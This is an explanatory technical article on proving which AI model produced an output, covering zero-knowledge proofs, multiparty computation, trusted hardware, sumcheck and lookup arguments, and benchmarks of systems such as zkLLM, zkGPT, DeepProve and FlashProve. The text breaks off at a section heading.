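# Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Multiparty Computation for Verifying AI Computation Without Trusted Hardware

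## What has to be proved, and what proofs and shared computation can do

Inference means running a trained AI model on an input. A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens, each a word or part of one. Verifiable inference gives the recipient of a model's output some evidence of which model produced it. A customer, for example, pays for answers from a named model but receives only text. An outside evaluator who has tested a model for dangerous behaviour needs to know that the company now serves that same model to the public. A company that has agreed to slow its own development if a competitor does too wants to check that the competitor's answers come from its declared model.

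The customer's position is the best studied. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, explain that a provider might swap in a smaller model, or a copy of the same model that stores its numbers less precisely (a quantised copy), because it needs less memory and computing. They then tried to detect such swaps from outside. Text classifiers scored about 50%, no better than guessing, at telling four models from their quantised copies. A statistical test did better on larger models, but no better than chance when the provider swapped only a fifth of the answers. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists other ways to save money, such as shortening the context window, reducing the budget for hidden reasoning, or reusing a stored answer to an earlier, similar request.

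Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes the evaluator's problem as the reverse of the customer's. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) points out that test results no longer apply if the company has modified the model since the test, and the evaluator has no way to notice. The rival's case is newer. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes a November 2026 statement by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that proofs of inference "could contribute to a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements". However, such a proof covers one output and cannot rule out other models running elsewhere.

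### The claim

One mathematical claim serves all of these people. The company publishes, once, a short value C that fixes the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produced) without revealing them. This value is a model commitment. Then, for each input x and output y, the company claims:

*Given C, x and y, the prover knows weights W such that W opens C and y = M(W, x).*

M is the public recipe for the computation, which specifies which numbers to multiply, in what order, and with what rounding. "W opens C" means that W is the set of weights the company fixed when it published C. The prover makes the claim and the verifier checks it. The verifier holds C, x and y but never sees W. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides a proof system into three programs. The first prepares public keys for M. The prover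 runs the second to turn x, y and W into a proof. The verifier runs the third, which takes the proof and the public values and returns yes or no. Researchers call the use of such proofs in machine learning zkML.

Language models usually pick each token at random from a weighted list, so one x can lead to many y. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore writes the claim as y = F(W, x, r), where r is a random seed that the server did not choose. A server that could choose r could try seeds until one gave the answer it wanted, and any answer found this way would pass the check.

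The proof must also establish that the prover knows weights that open C, because proving only that such weights exist would show almost nothing. C may be only 32 bytes long, and there are vastly more possible sets of weights than 32-byte values, so other weights that open C exist in principle, although nobody can find them.

The evaluator can now ask for proofs during testing, record the C they refer to, and later check that public answers come with proofs for the same C. The customer and the rival compare C with the value the company published for the model it named.

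### Five properties

Completeness means that an honest prover passes. A company that runs the promised model on "What is the capital of Peru?" and returns the model's answer can always produce a proof that the verifier accepts.

Soundness means that a cheating prover can get a false claim accepted only with negligible, or at least a stated, probability. If C fixes a model with 70 billion weights and the company answers with one of 8 billion, the company should have no practical way to make a valid proof for that answer. Solberg calculates a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³ for the interactive form of the Sable proof, or roughly one chance in 10³¹.

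A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim, so a competitor could collect a million such proofs about a closed model and be no closer to copying it. Some builders give up this property. Sable's proofs reveal some values from inside the computation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so he offers the system for models whose weights are already public. Zero-knowledge proofs can also leave parts of a model visible. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, hides the weights but not the architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

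Succinctness means that the proof is short and quick to check compared with the computation itself. Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, has 400 billion weights. According to Help Net Security, a FlashProve proof for a 1,024-token request to it is 18.78 MB, and one CPU thread checks it in about 21 seconds. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, is 134.8 MiB, and one CPU core checks it in 19 seconds. These proofs are large to attach to a chat message, but downloading and checking one is far less work than downloading and running the model. Cryptographers call a short zero-knowledge proof that needs no interaction between prover and verifier a zkSNARK.

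Public verifiability means that anyone who holds the proof can check it. A newspaper that receives an answer and its proof from a source could check both a year later without asking the company or having the weights.

### Commitments

A commitment uses a hash function, a public function that turns any data into a short string. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same string. A Merkle tree, a common construction, cuts the weights into pieces, hashes each piece, and then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. With a million pieces the tree has 20 levels, so to reveal one piece the prover sends it with 20 neighbouring hashes. The verifier then recomputes the root and compares it with C.

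A commitment is binding if the company cannot later produce different weights that fit the same C. To do that with a Merkle tree, it would need two different inputs with the same hash, and for a good hash function nobody knows how to find them. A commitment is hiding if nobody can learn anything about W from C. A plain Merkle root does not fully hide W, because a person with a leaked copy of the weights can hash it and confirm that the copy is genuine. Mixing secret random numbers into the data before hashing prevents this.

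For an open model, the plain root is the better choice because anyone can download the weights and recompute it, and Solberg notes that it works for any number of proofs. A hiding commitment may support only a limited number. By Solberg's count, FlashProve's covers at most 688,127 batches of proofs, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch, after which the company has to commit again.

### Random questions without a conversation

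Proof systems get most of their power from random checks. Suppose a prover claims that A × B = D, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of matrix products like this one. Recomputing the product takes about 69 billion multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random vector v and compare A(Bv) with Dv, which takes about 50 million. If D is wrong, the two results differ with high probability. This test is called Freivalds' algorithm. Proofs for whole models use more elaborate relatives of it, the sumcheck and lookup arguments described in the next section.

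The prover must commit to D before learning v, because a prover who knew v in advance could choose a false D that gives the right Dv. In a live exchange, the verifier sends v only after the prover has committed to D. When the proof is stored in a file, there is no live verifier to send v, so the Fiat-Shamir method has the prover compute v by hashing everything it has committed to so far. If the prover changes one entry of D, v changes unpredictably. The verifier recomputes the hash to confirm that the prover did not pick v freely.

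Deriving the questions from a hash also makes a proof publicly verifiable, because the two sides cannot agree on the questions beforehand. The record of a live exchange convinces only the verifier who asked the questions, since an outsider cannot rule out such an agreement.

The drawback is that a cheat can now make repeated attempts in private, altering D, computing the hash and checking whether the resulting v would let it pass. A one-in-two-billion chance of success is low enough if the cheat gets a single attempt, but not if it can make billions of attempts on a GPU. Sable therefore draws its questions from sets of at least 2¹²⁴ values, and Song sets the parameters of FlashProve-Next so that a cheat can make up to 2⁶⁴ hash queries and still have at most a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of success. Both calculations assume that the hash function behaves like a truly random one, which cryptographers widely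 accept but cannot prove.

### Whole numbers and floating point

The matrix test above only works with exact arithmetic. With rounding errors, A(Bv) and Dv would differ even for an honest prover, and the verifier would have to decide how much difference to accept. So proof systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a large prime p, keeping only the remainder on division by p after every step. Addition, multiplication and division (except by zero) are exact in this system, and a wrong D passes one random test with probability at most 1/p.

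Models run in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. Solberg points out that a GPU's results change with the program it runs, the shape of the batch and the order of its sums, and that a single different token changes every token after it. Cai and colleagues saw this in practice when they compared the outputs of commercial services running Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B with those of their own copies on 100 prompts. Even with random sampling switched off, the outputs never matched exactly.

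Most zkML builders therefore prove a version of the model rewritten in whole-number arithmetic. They round weights and intermediate values to small integers (quantisation) and replace functions such as the exponential with lookup tables. They also have to prevent numbers from wrapping around, because a prover could otherwise pass off one number as another. Modulo 13, for example, 15 and 2 are the same. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, and a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit integers can reach 537 million, so Solberg attaches bounds to every step to keep the true values below p. A larger prime, such as FlashProve's 64-bit one, leaves more room but slows the arithmetic.

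The integer version of a model is about as able as the original but will often word things differently. For Qwen2.5-32B on the WikiText-2 text collection, Solberg found that the integer version's first choice of token matched the 16-bit floating-point model's at 86.3% of positions, and that its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. For two Qwen3 models, he measured scores within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

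Song thinks this undermines the whole approach. Providers run floating-point software because it is fast, and if the integer version would have produced a different token anywhere in the answer, an honest provider cannot make a proof, so completeness fails. Solberg argues that the server must serve the integer version itself. That solves the problem in principle, but providers would have to replace software they have spent years tuning. Song would rather check the floating-point run directly and allow for rounding, which supports only a weaker claim. At his default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Solberg's claim is more useful to a customer, provided that some company is willing to serve the model that way.

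### Computing together

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a result together without seeing each other's inputs. In a typical arrangement for a language model, the customer supplies the prompt, the company supplies the weights, and two or three separately owned servers compute on fragments of both. Each server's fragments look random on their own (a later section explains this technique, called secret sharing). The customer receives the answer and learns nothing else about the weights. The servers have to exchange messages throughout the calculation, and this communication is a large part of why MPC is slow, according to *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026).

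The privacy depends on the servers keeping their fragments apart, because if enough of them pool what they hold, they can rebuild the prompt and the weights without anyone else noticing. Every MPC protocol therefore specifies how many parties may collude and how badly they may behave. A semi-honest adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from what it sees, while a malicious one may also deviate from it. Protection against semi-honest parties is of little use to a customer who suspects that the company runs the wrong model, because running the wrong model is a deviation. Even a protocol that withstands malicious parties mainly reassures its participants, and it usually leaves no proof for an outsider to check later. Peng and colleagues rate MPC's verification as "limited" and that of zero-knowledge proofs as "strong". MPC by itself also does not tie the company's fragments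 to a published C, so a company could feed in other weights.

### What a trusted chip asks for, and what it costs

Hardware attestation is the practical alternative, and cloud companies already use it. A trusted execution environment is an isolated, encrypted area of a processor that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes attestation as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, with a chain of signatures leading back to the manufacturer. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a design in which a security chip measures each stage of start-up and reports a hash of the result. A separate key server releases the decryption keys only if the hash matches the expected one.

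The user has to trust the chip vendor's signing keys and firmware, and that the chip does not leak secrets through side channels such as timing. The user also has to trust the machine's physical security. Anthropic wrote that it would rely on its compute providers to secure the data centre and the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart. NVIDIA's white paper on its H100 GPU puts "Sophisticated Physical attacks" out of scope, as noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports, and researchers have published physical attacks on such hardware. This is a problem for a customer who suspects the provider, since the provider may well control the building where the machine stands. Attestation also identifies only software, so identifying a model requires more. Cai and colleagues call for open-source serving software and a way to check the hash of the weights.

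Attestation slows inference only slightly when the GPU serves many requests at once. Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on one H100 with and without the protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell from 971 to 943 tokens per second, a loss of 2.9%. With a single request, it fell from 117 to 99, a loss of 15.4%. The loss is probably larger for a single request because the protection adds a fixed delay to each command sent to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that on the newer B200, each command crosses an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer, whether it serves one request or many.

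Later measurements vary widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports losses of 4–8% on H100s, shrinking as batches and inputs grow. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found throughput gaps of 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. These percentages are relative to the slower, protected throughput. Relative to unprotected throughput, which Cai uses, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%. On B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 1–3% for well-configured serving and 30–40% with stock software. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, and assumed the hardware was secure, so their low figures reflect what careful tuning can achieve rather than what a typical provider will see.

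Builders of proof systems use "hardware-free" to mean that nobody has to trust a chip, but their provers still run on GPUs. FlashProve's prover needs a GPU with 80 GB of memory and about 290 GB of memory in the host machine, while its verifier needs only a CPU. A faulty or tampered GPU can spoil a proof or leak its owner's secrets, but it cannot make a false claim pass. The main drawback is prover overhead, the computation needed to produce a proof divided by the computation needed to run the model without one. On one RTX PRO 6000 GPU, Solberg's proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Help Net Security gives FlashProve's overhead on Llama 4 Maverick as about 72 times per GPU, and about 94 times at the heaviest load, compared with ordinary serving of the same model on eight H100s.

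## Proving every step of a language model, from ZKML to DeepProve

Most language models are transformers, which pass a text through a stack of similar layers. GPT-2, a small 2019 OpenAI model that many builders of proof systems use for testing, has 12 of them. Inside a layer, the text is a matrix with one row per token. The layer multiplies that matrix by weight matrices, mixes information between the tokens (a step called attention), and transforms and rescales the results with functions such as the exponential and the square root. The matrix products take little computation to prove, and most of the difficulty lies in the functions between them.

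### Freivalds' check on a small example

Written row by row, the matrices A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] have the product D = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. A prover sends D, and the verifier tests it with the vector r = (1, 1).

The verifier first computes Br = (5 + 6, 7 + 8) = (11, 15), and then A(Br) = (11 + 30, 33 + 60) = (41, 93). It also computes Dr = (19 + 22, 43 + 50) = (41, 93). The two results match, so the verifier accepts D. If the prover had changed the last entry of D from 50 to 51, Dr would have been (41, 94), and the verifier would have rejected D.

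Two errors can cancel, though. A cheating prover who expected r = (1, 1) could send the second row as (44, 49), which also adds up to 93. With r = (1, 2) the verifier would catch this, because A(Br) is (63, 143) while the false D gives (63, 142). The false row differs from the true one by (1, −1), which cancels only when both entries of r are equal. If the verifier picks each entry at random from p possible values, this happens with probability 1/p. The same reasoning applies to any error in any matrix. Once the other entries of r are fixed, at most one value of the remaining entry can make the error cancel.

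A customer still could not use this check on a commercial model, since the verifier needs A, B and D in full. One of these matrices usually holds the company's secret weights. Even if the weights were public, the customer would have to read billions of them to check one answer.

### The sumcheck protocol

Sumcheck lets the verifier test the same product while receiving only a few dozen numbers. The prover first turns each matrix into a polynomial that returns the matrix's entries when its variables are the row and column numbers, counted from 0. For the matrices above these are:

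- Ã(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y
- B̃(y, z) = 5 + 2y + z
- D̃(x, z) = 19 + 24x + 3z + 4xz

Setting x = 1 and y = 0 in Ã gives 3, the first entry of A's second row. Unlike a matrix, a polynomial also has values at points such as x = 3. The rule for matrix multiplication becomes D̃(x, z) = Ã(x, 0)·B̃(0, z) + Ã(x, 1)·B̃(1, z), and it holds at every x and z.

After the prover has committed to D, the verifier picks a random point, say x = 3 and z = 5. (The example uses ordinary whole numbers; a real system keeps only remainders modulo p.) The prover must now show that D̃(3, 5) = 19 + 72 + 15 + 60 = 166 equals q(0) + q(1), where q(t) = Ã(3, t)·B̃(t, 5). It sends q(t) = 70 + 24t + 2t², and the verifier checks that q(0) + q(1) = 70 + 96 = 166. The verifier then picks another random number, say t = 4, and computes q(4) = 198. The prover reveals Ã(3, 4) = 11 and B̃(4, 5) = 18, and the verifier checks that their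 product is also 198.

If a cheating prover changes the last entry of D to 51 again, the polynomial for D becomes 19 + 24x + 3z + 5xz, which equals 181 at (3, 5). The honest q's values at 0 and 1 don't add up to 181, so the prover has to send a different quadratic whose values do. Two different quadratics agree at two points at most, so the verifier's random t exposes the false one unless t is one of those points.

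Larger matrices need more rounds. If A and B have 2^ℓ rows and columns, each row or column number consists of ℓ bits, and the protocol removes one bit per round:

1. The verifier sends random points u and w, each made of ℓ numbers. The claim to prove is H₀ = D̃(u, w), a sum of 2^ℓ terms Ã(u, y)·B̃(y, w), one for each setting of the bits of y.
2. In round 1 the prover leaves the first bit of y as a variable t, adds up the terms over all the other bits, and sends the resulting quadratic q₁(t). The verifier checks that q₁(0) + q₁(1) = H₀, sends a random r₁, and sets H₁ = q₁(r₁).
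3. Each later round i treats the next bit in the same way. The verifier checks that qᵢ(0) + qᵢ(1) = Hᵢ₋₁ and sets Hᵢ = qᵢ(rᵢ).
4. After ℓ rounds no bits remain. The prover opens Ã(u, r) and B̃(r, w), where r = (r₁, …, r_ℓ), and the verifier checks that their product is H_ℓ.

A cheating prover can succeed by chance in any one round with probability at most 2/p, or 2ℓ/p over all rounds. The wrong D̃ might also agree with the right one at (u, w), with probability at most 2ℓ/p, so the total soundness error is at most 4ℓ/p. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, ℓ is 12 and the bound is 48/p. With a prime of 2.1 billion, that is about one chance in 44 million, which is too high under Fiat-Shamir. Builders therefore draw the random numbers from a much larger set, as Solberg does, or use primes of about 256 bits.

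Proving the product is far less work for the prover than computing it, which takes 69 billion multiplications. Reducing A and B to the 4,096 values each that the sum needs takes about 34 million. The rounds themselves take 6·2^ℓ − 10 multiplications and as many additions, or 24,566 of each here, according to *Sparsity-Aware Protocol for ZK-friendly ML Models* by Li, Liang and Dong. The verifier receives three numbers per round, 36 in all. Li and colleagues also designed a version in which the prover's work grows only with the number of non-zero weights, so models with many zeros could need even less. For networks whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1, their theoretical estimate is a 45-fold saving over protocols that ignore the zeros.

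This advantage grows with the length of the text. For a single token, the layer multiplies a vector by a matrix, which takes about as many multiplications as the matrix has entries, and the prover has to go through all of those entries anyway. With 1,000 tokens, the server does a thousand times as much work on the matrix, but the prover still goes through the entries only once. Proving a long text in one go therefore takes much less computation per token than proving each token separately.

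In the last step, the prover shows that Ã(u, r) is correct using a polynomial commitment, a short value that fixes a whole polynomial and lets the prover later prove its value at any point. A Merkle tree alone isn't enough because it opens single entries, and Ã(u, r) combines every entry of the matrix. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) uses a scheme called Hyrax, in which the commitment size and the time to check an opening grow with the square root of the number of weights. The quadratics also reveal combinations of the hidden numbers, so a zero-knowledge prover adds random polynomials to mask them.

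### Linking the layers: the GKR protocol

If the prover ran a separate sumcheck for every matrix product, it would have to commit to every intermediate matrix, and a transformer produces many of them. The GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, avoids most of these commitments by working backwards from the output.

The verifier has the output, so it can evaluate the output's polynomial at a random point itself. A sumcheck reduces that value to claims about the two matrices that produced the output. One matrix holds weights, and the prover opens it against the model commitment. The other is the previous layer's output, and the claim about its value at a random point starts the next sumcheck. This continues back to the first layer, whose input the verifier also knows. The prover never commits to the intermediate matrices.

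In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) describe the general version, which handles any layered calculation. They write each value in a layer as a sum over all pairs of values in the previous layer, with each term multiplied by a "wiring" function that is 1 where an addition or multiplication connects the two and 0 elsewhere. Each layer's sumcheck ends with two claims about the previous layer, which the verifier merges into one using random multipliers.

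Under Fiat-Shamir, each random number depends on all the earlier steps, so the prover must finish one layer before starting on the next one down. GKR also saves commitments only where the calculation consists of additions and multiplications. For everything else, the prover has to supply extra values and commit to them.

### Softmax, normalisation and activation functions

In sumcheck, the prover needs to send only three numbers per round because the polynomials have low degree. The exponential, the square root and the activation function ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) are not polynomials. A polynomial that matches an arbitrary function at all 65,536 values of a 16-bit number can need degree 65,535, which would require the prover to send tens of thousands of numbers per round. Matrix products in an integer version of the model run into the same problem, because adding up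 thousands of products of 8-bit numbers gives a result of up to about 30 bits. The model has to round this result back to 8 bits before the next layer, and rounding is not a polynomial either.

Earlier systems split each number into bits and proved the function bit by bit, which multiplied the prover's work. With lookup arguments, both sides instead agree on a public table of correct input-output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table.

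Many systems prove this with an identity about fractions. Suppose the table is T = (0, 1, 2, 3) and the prover used the values S = (2, 2, 3). The prover counts how often it used each table entry, giving m = (0, 0, 2, 1). The verifier picks a random β. Each used value s contributes 1/(β + s) to one sum, and each table entry t with count c contributes c/(β + t) to the other. With β = 1, the used values give 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 11/12, and the table gives 2/3 + 1/4 = 11/12. If the prover had used 5, which is not in the table, the two sums could not match at every β. But a prover who knew β would be 1 could cheat with S = (2, 2, 5) by claiming the counts (0, 1, 1, 0), since both sums are then 5/6. At β = 2 the sums are 9/14 and 7/12. The prover must therefore commit to S and m before the verifier picks β, as it does with D in a matrix check. For a table of pairs, the verifier merges each input and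 output into one number with another random multiplier.

Sun and colleagues call their version tlookup. The prover commits to the fractions and proves by sumcheck that each one is correct and that the sums agree. A GPU can do this work in parallel, whereas most earlier lookup arguments had to run one step at a time. The work grows with the number of lookups plus the size of the table, so builders keep tables small. Peng and colleagues describe a framework that cuts long inputs into pieces of 5 to 12 bits and looks up each piece separately.

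Normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a layer from growing or shrinking too far, divides by a root mean square. The prover can supply the root and let the verifier check it by multiplication. To prove that the square root of 50, rounded down to a whole number, is 7, the prover shows that 50 − 7² and (8² − 1) − 50 are both in a table of small non-negative numbers.

Softmax is the hardest case. Attention uses it to turn a row of scores into weights that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of every score and dividing by the total. Each result depends on the whole row, so a single table would need an entry for every possible row. With 16-bit scores, a row of just two would need 4.3 billion entries. Sun and colleagues avoid this in their zkAttn protocol:

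1. Sumcheck proves the matrix product that gives the scores.
2. The prover subtracts one constant from every score in a row, chosen so that the exponentials add up to 1 without any division. For the scores 2 and 1 the constant is about 2.313, and the exponentials of −0.313 and −1.313 are 0.731 and 0.269, the correct softmax values.
3. The prover splits each shifted score into digits. The exponential of −1.313 is the product of the exponentials of −1, −0.3, −0.01 and −0.003, so four tables of ten entries replace one table of ten thousand.
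4. The verifier never checks the constant itself, which would be difficult. It checks only that each row of results adds up to 1, because just one constant makes that true.
5. A second matrix product applies the resulting weights to the text.

Rounding makes each of these steps slightly inexact. Lagrange Labs reports on the code page for DeepProve, a proof system discussed below, that GPT-2's results with 12-bit numbers have a cosine similarity of at least 99.6% to the floating-point model's. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point the same way.

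### From one hour for GPT-2 to 174 tokens a minute

Cao, Cosby and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Intelligence*, timed six proof systems on multi-layer perceptrons, simple networks of matrix products and activation functions, without attention. Proofs of language models were then at an early stage. Li and colleagues cite a result in which proving one word of output from a model with 1.5 billion weights took 90 hours.

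ZKML, a 2024 compiler, translated ordinary machine-learning models into the input format of halo2, a general-purpose proof system. It took 3,652 seconds, about an hour, to prove a distilled (shrunken) GPT-2. The same year, Sun and colleagues published zkLLM, which was built for transformers and used sumcheck for the matrix products and the lookups described above for the rest. Proving a forward pass of Llama-2-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights, over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU. The proof was under 200 kB, and verifying it took one to three seconds.

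*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) went back to CPUs and proved GPT-2 inference in under 25 seconds, a reported 185 times faster than ZKML. Part of the speedup came from merging the checks for several non-linear steps, and part from combining many model layers into fewer circuit layers so that more work could run in parallel. However, zkGPT's proving time depends heavily on the set-up. When Sanjaya and colleagues ran it on 64 tokens with a 192-core machine, it took 147.7 seconds and 240 GB of memory. Their time includes committing to the model's weights, which may explain part of the gap, since a server could do this once and reuse the result. They also found that going from 16 threads to 192 cut the time only from 160.5 seconds to 147.7, because the threads spent their time waiting for memory.

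zkComposer is their answer. It cuts the model between layers and proves each piece separately, at the same time. The prover commits to the values at each cut, and both neighbouring proofs use the same commitment, so neither can assume different values. Random masks keep these values secret even though the verifier opens each commitment more than once. Because each piece has its own chain of random numbers, no piece has to wait for another. With 12 pieces, one per GPT-2 layer, proving fell from 147.7 to 30.6 seconds on the same machine. For longer texts Sanjaya and colleagues also cut between groups of tokens, and with 48 pieces a 256-token input took 88.5 seconds, 6.84 times faster than zkGPT. The price was a larger proof (2 MB) and a slower check (2.9 seconds). A company short of memory can instead prove the pieces one after another. For 64 tokens this cut peak memory from 240.5 to 31.9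 GB, but nearly doubled the time.

All of these systems prove a forward pass. A chatbot's answer takes one forward pass for each new token, and proving each pass separately would mean re-proving all the earlier tokens every time. For a 512-token text, that means proving 131,328 token positions instead of 512. Servers avoid the repetition by storing intermediate results and reading them back, but proving those reads and writes also takes a lot of computation. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) instead proves the finished text. A transformer's result at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so one pass over the whole text shows what the model would have chosen at every step. The prover then shows that each token of the answer is the one with the highest score. The paper reports about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for the 270-million-weight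 version of Google's Gemma 3, with proofs checked in 1 to 3.7 seconds. Splitting the work among several machines raised the speed to 1,855 tokens a minute.

*OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) takes a more modular approach, combining a separate non-interactive proof for each basic operation into proofs for whole models, so that a new architecture does not need a new proof system. It reports smaller proofs and faster checking, and better performance than earlier end-to-end systems.

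The table lists runs for which the model, machine, proving time, checking time and proof size are all known. Machines and text lengths differ between runs, so only zkGPT and zkComposer, which ran on the same machine with the same input, can be compared directly.

| System | Model and input | Hardware | Proving | Checking | Proof | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B, 2,048 tokens | one A100 GPU (40 GB) | 803 s | 1–3 s | under 200 kB | Sun and colleagues |
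| zkGPT | GPT-2, 64 tokens | 192 CPU cores | 147.7 s | 0.33 s | 109 KB | Sanjaya and colleagues |
| zkComposer, 12 pieces | GPT-2, 64 tokens | 192 CPU cores | 30.6 s | 0.27 s | 269 KB | Sanjaya and colleagues |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 512 tokens | 24 CPU cores | 7.6 min | 1.3 s | 10.7 MiB | Lagrange Labs |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 512 tokens | 24 CPU cores | 19 min | 4.3 s | 27 MiB | Lagrange Labs |

The DeepProve rows work out to 67 and 27 tokens a minute, well below the 174 and 86 in the paper. The higher figures are peak rates on the faster of two machines, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026).

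### Whole models and parts of models

Researchers disagree about how much of a model each proof covers. Sun and colleagues describe zkLLM's proof as covering the entire inference process. Gailly and colleagues write that zkLLM deals only with particular components, such as softmax, and that zkGPT is a partial proof of concept for a single token. They are promoting a competing system, but tests of zkLLM's public code partly support their doubts. Xia and colleagues found that the version they tested did not tie the weight values to the claim, so a proof still passed after they changed the weights. The flaw is in the code, not the published protocol, but it means that nobody could use this code to catch a company that swaps models. The code was also slower than the paper suggests. At 47.8 seconds per layer, proving Llama-2 with 7 billion weights would take about 25 minutes for 2,048 tokens,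 nearly twice the published time for the 13-billion version.

DeepProve has the clearest claim to cover a whole model. Lagrange Labs lists every layer of GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2 as proved, from turning tokens into numbers to choosing the next token. Xia and colleagues measured 57.1 tokens a minute for Gemma 3, close to the published 64 for the same setting. But DeepProve's timer starts only after the prover has run the integer version of the model and recorded every intermediate value. With that step included, the 512-token proof took 1,615 seconds, or about 19 tokens a minute. Xia and colleagues could not get the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 to run in any configuration.

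zkComposer's GPT-2 proofs use zkGPT's description of the model, so they cover whatever zkGPT covers. *NanoZK* (2026) measures only parts. Its proofs of a full transformer block go up to a width of 128 numbers per token, while GPT-2 uses 768, and its time for GPT-2's size is a projection. It also proves each layer separately, which allows a verifier to audit only some of them.

A company called Attestable has published a much faster result, 53 tokens per second on one H100 GPU for Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion weights. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that Attestable calls these alpha results, does not name its proof system and has released nothing that would let an outsider repeat the measurement. Until outsiders can repeat it, there is little reason to compare the figure with the others.

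### The thousandfold blow-up

*The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao et al.) reports that a small network took about 0.008 seconds to run and 0.6 seconds to prove in zero knowledge, a factor of 75. Recomputing the paper's cost equations gives the same ratio. But as noze noticed, just after those timings the paper describes "on the order of a 1000x compute blowup", which is the overhead that zero-knowledge proofs of machine learning are reputed to have.

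Proving a transformer's computation takes much longer than running it, but the reported ratios vary widely. On Sanjaya and colleagues' machine, GPT-2 took 94.55 milliseconds to run, so zkGPT's proof took about 1,560 times as long and zkComposer's about 320 times. Xia and colleagues found that zkLLM took 249 to 341 times as long to prove a single layer as the same GPU took to run it. DeepProve's developers report ratios of 24 to about 1,000. The newest systems, Sable and FlashProve, both stay under 100.

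So a factor of a thousand describes zkGPT reasonably well but not the newest systems. The factor also depends on the baseline. A provider normally serves many requests at once on a GPU, which makes each token much cheaper to compute than in a test that runs one request on a CPU, so the same proof has a higher relative overhead.

### Where the time goes

Since sumcheck needs so few multiplications, the cost must come from elsewhere. Xia and colleagues name four causes:

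- **The arithmetic is slower.** AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while a prover calculates modulo a prime of 31 to 256 bits. One 256-bit multiplication takes many smaller ones.
- **The prover has to keep every intermediate value.** Cryptographers call this record the witness. An ordinary server can throw most of it away.
- **Commitments touch a lot of data.** With Merkle trees the prover encodes and hashes every committed number. With elliptic curves it combines millions of curve points, an operation called multi-scalar multiplication.
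- **The data does not fit.** The prover moves it between the GPU, main memory and disk.

They then measured how much time each part took in six provers, and no single part dominated in all of them. In zkLLM with 1,024 tokens, opening commitments took the largest share, 35.9%. With 2,048 tokens, producing the witness took 44% and opening fell to 25.5%. In ZKTorch, a compiler that does not rely on sumcheck, commitments took the largest share, 56.3%. In Expander, a GKR-based prover, the sumchecks took 80 to 85% of the time for one transformer block, and commitments and openings together took at most 5.5%. DeepProve spent 18 to 25% on commitments, but its timers cannot separate some of its lookups from the sumchecks.

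Some of the proving time stays fixed as the text grows. In a prover for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), opening the weights of a 7-billion-weight model took about 11.5 seconds whether the text had 64 or 2,048 tokens, while the time to open the intermediate values rose from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds.

Memory limited DeepProve before proving time did. It needed 60 GB of main memory for 64 tokens and 260 GB for 1,024, and it crashed on a GPU with 40 GB of GPU memory. Larger models need more of both, which helps explain why many published results stop at GPT-2.

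The choice of commitment scheme also affects proof size and speed. Xia and colleagues proved the same transformer block with elliptic-curve commitments and with hash-based ones. The hash-based proof was about seven times larger, but the prover took 9.3 seconds instead of about 14, and the verifier took 2.4 seconds instead of about 6. The two versions also used different primes, so the commitment scheme may not account for the whole difference.

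### What GPUs and special chips can speed up

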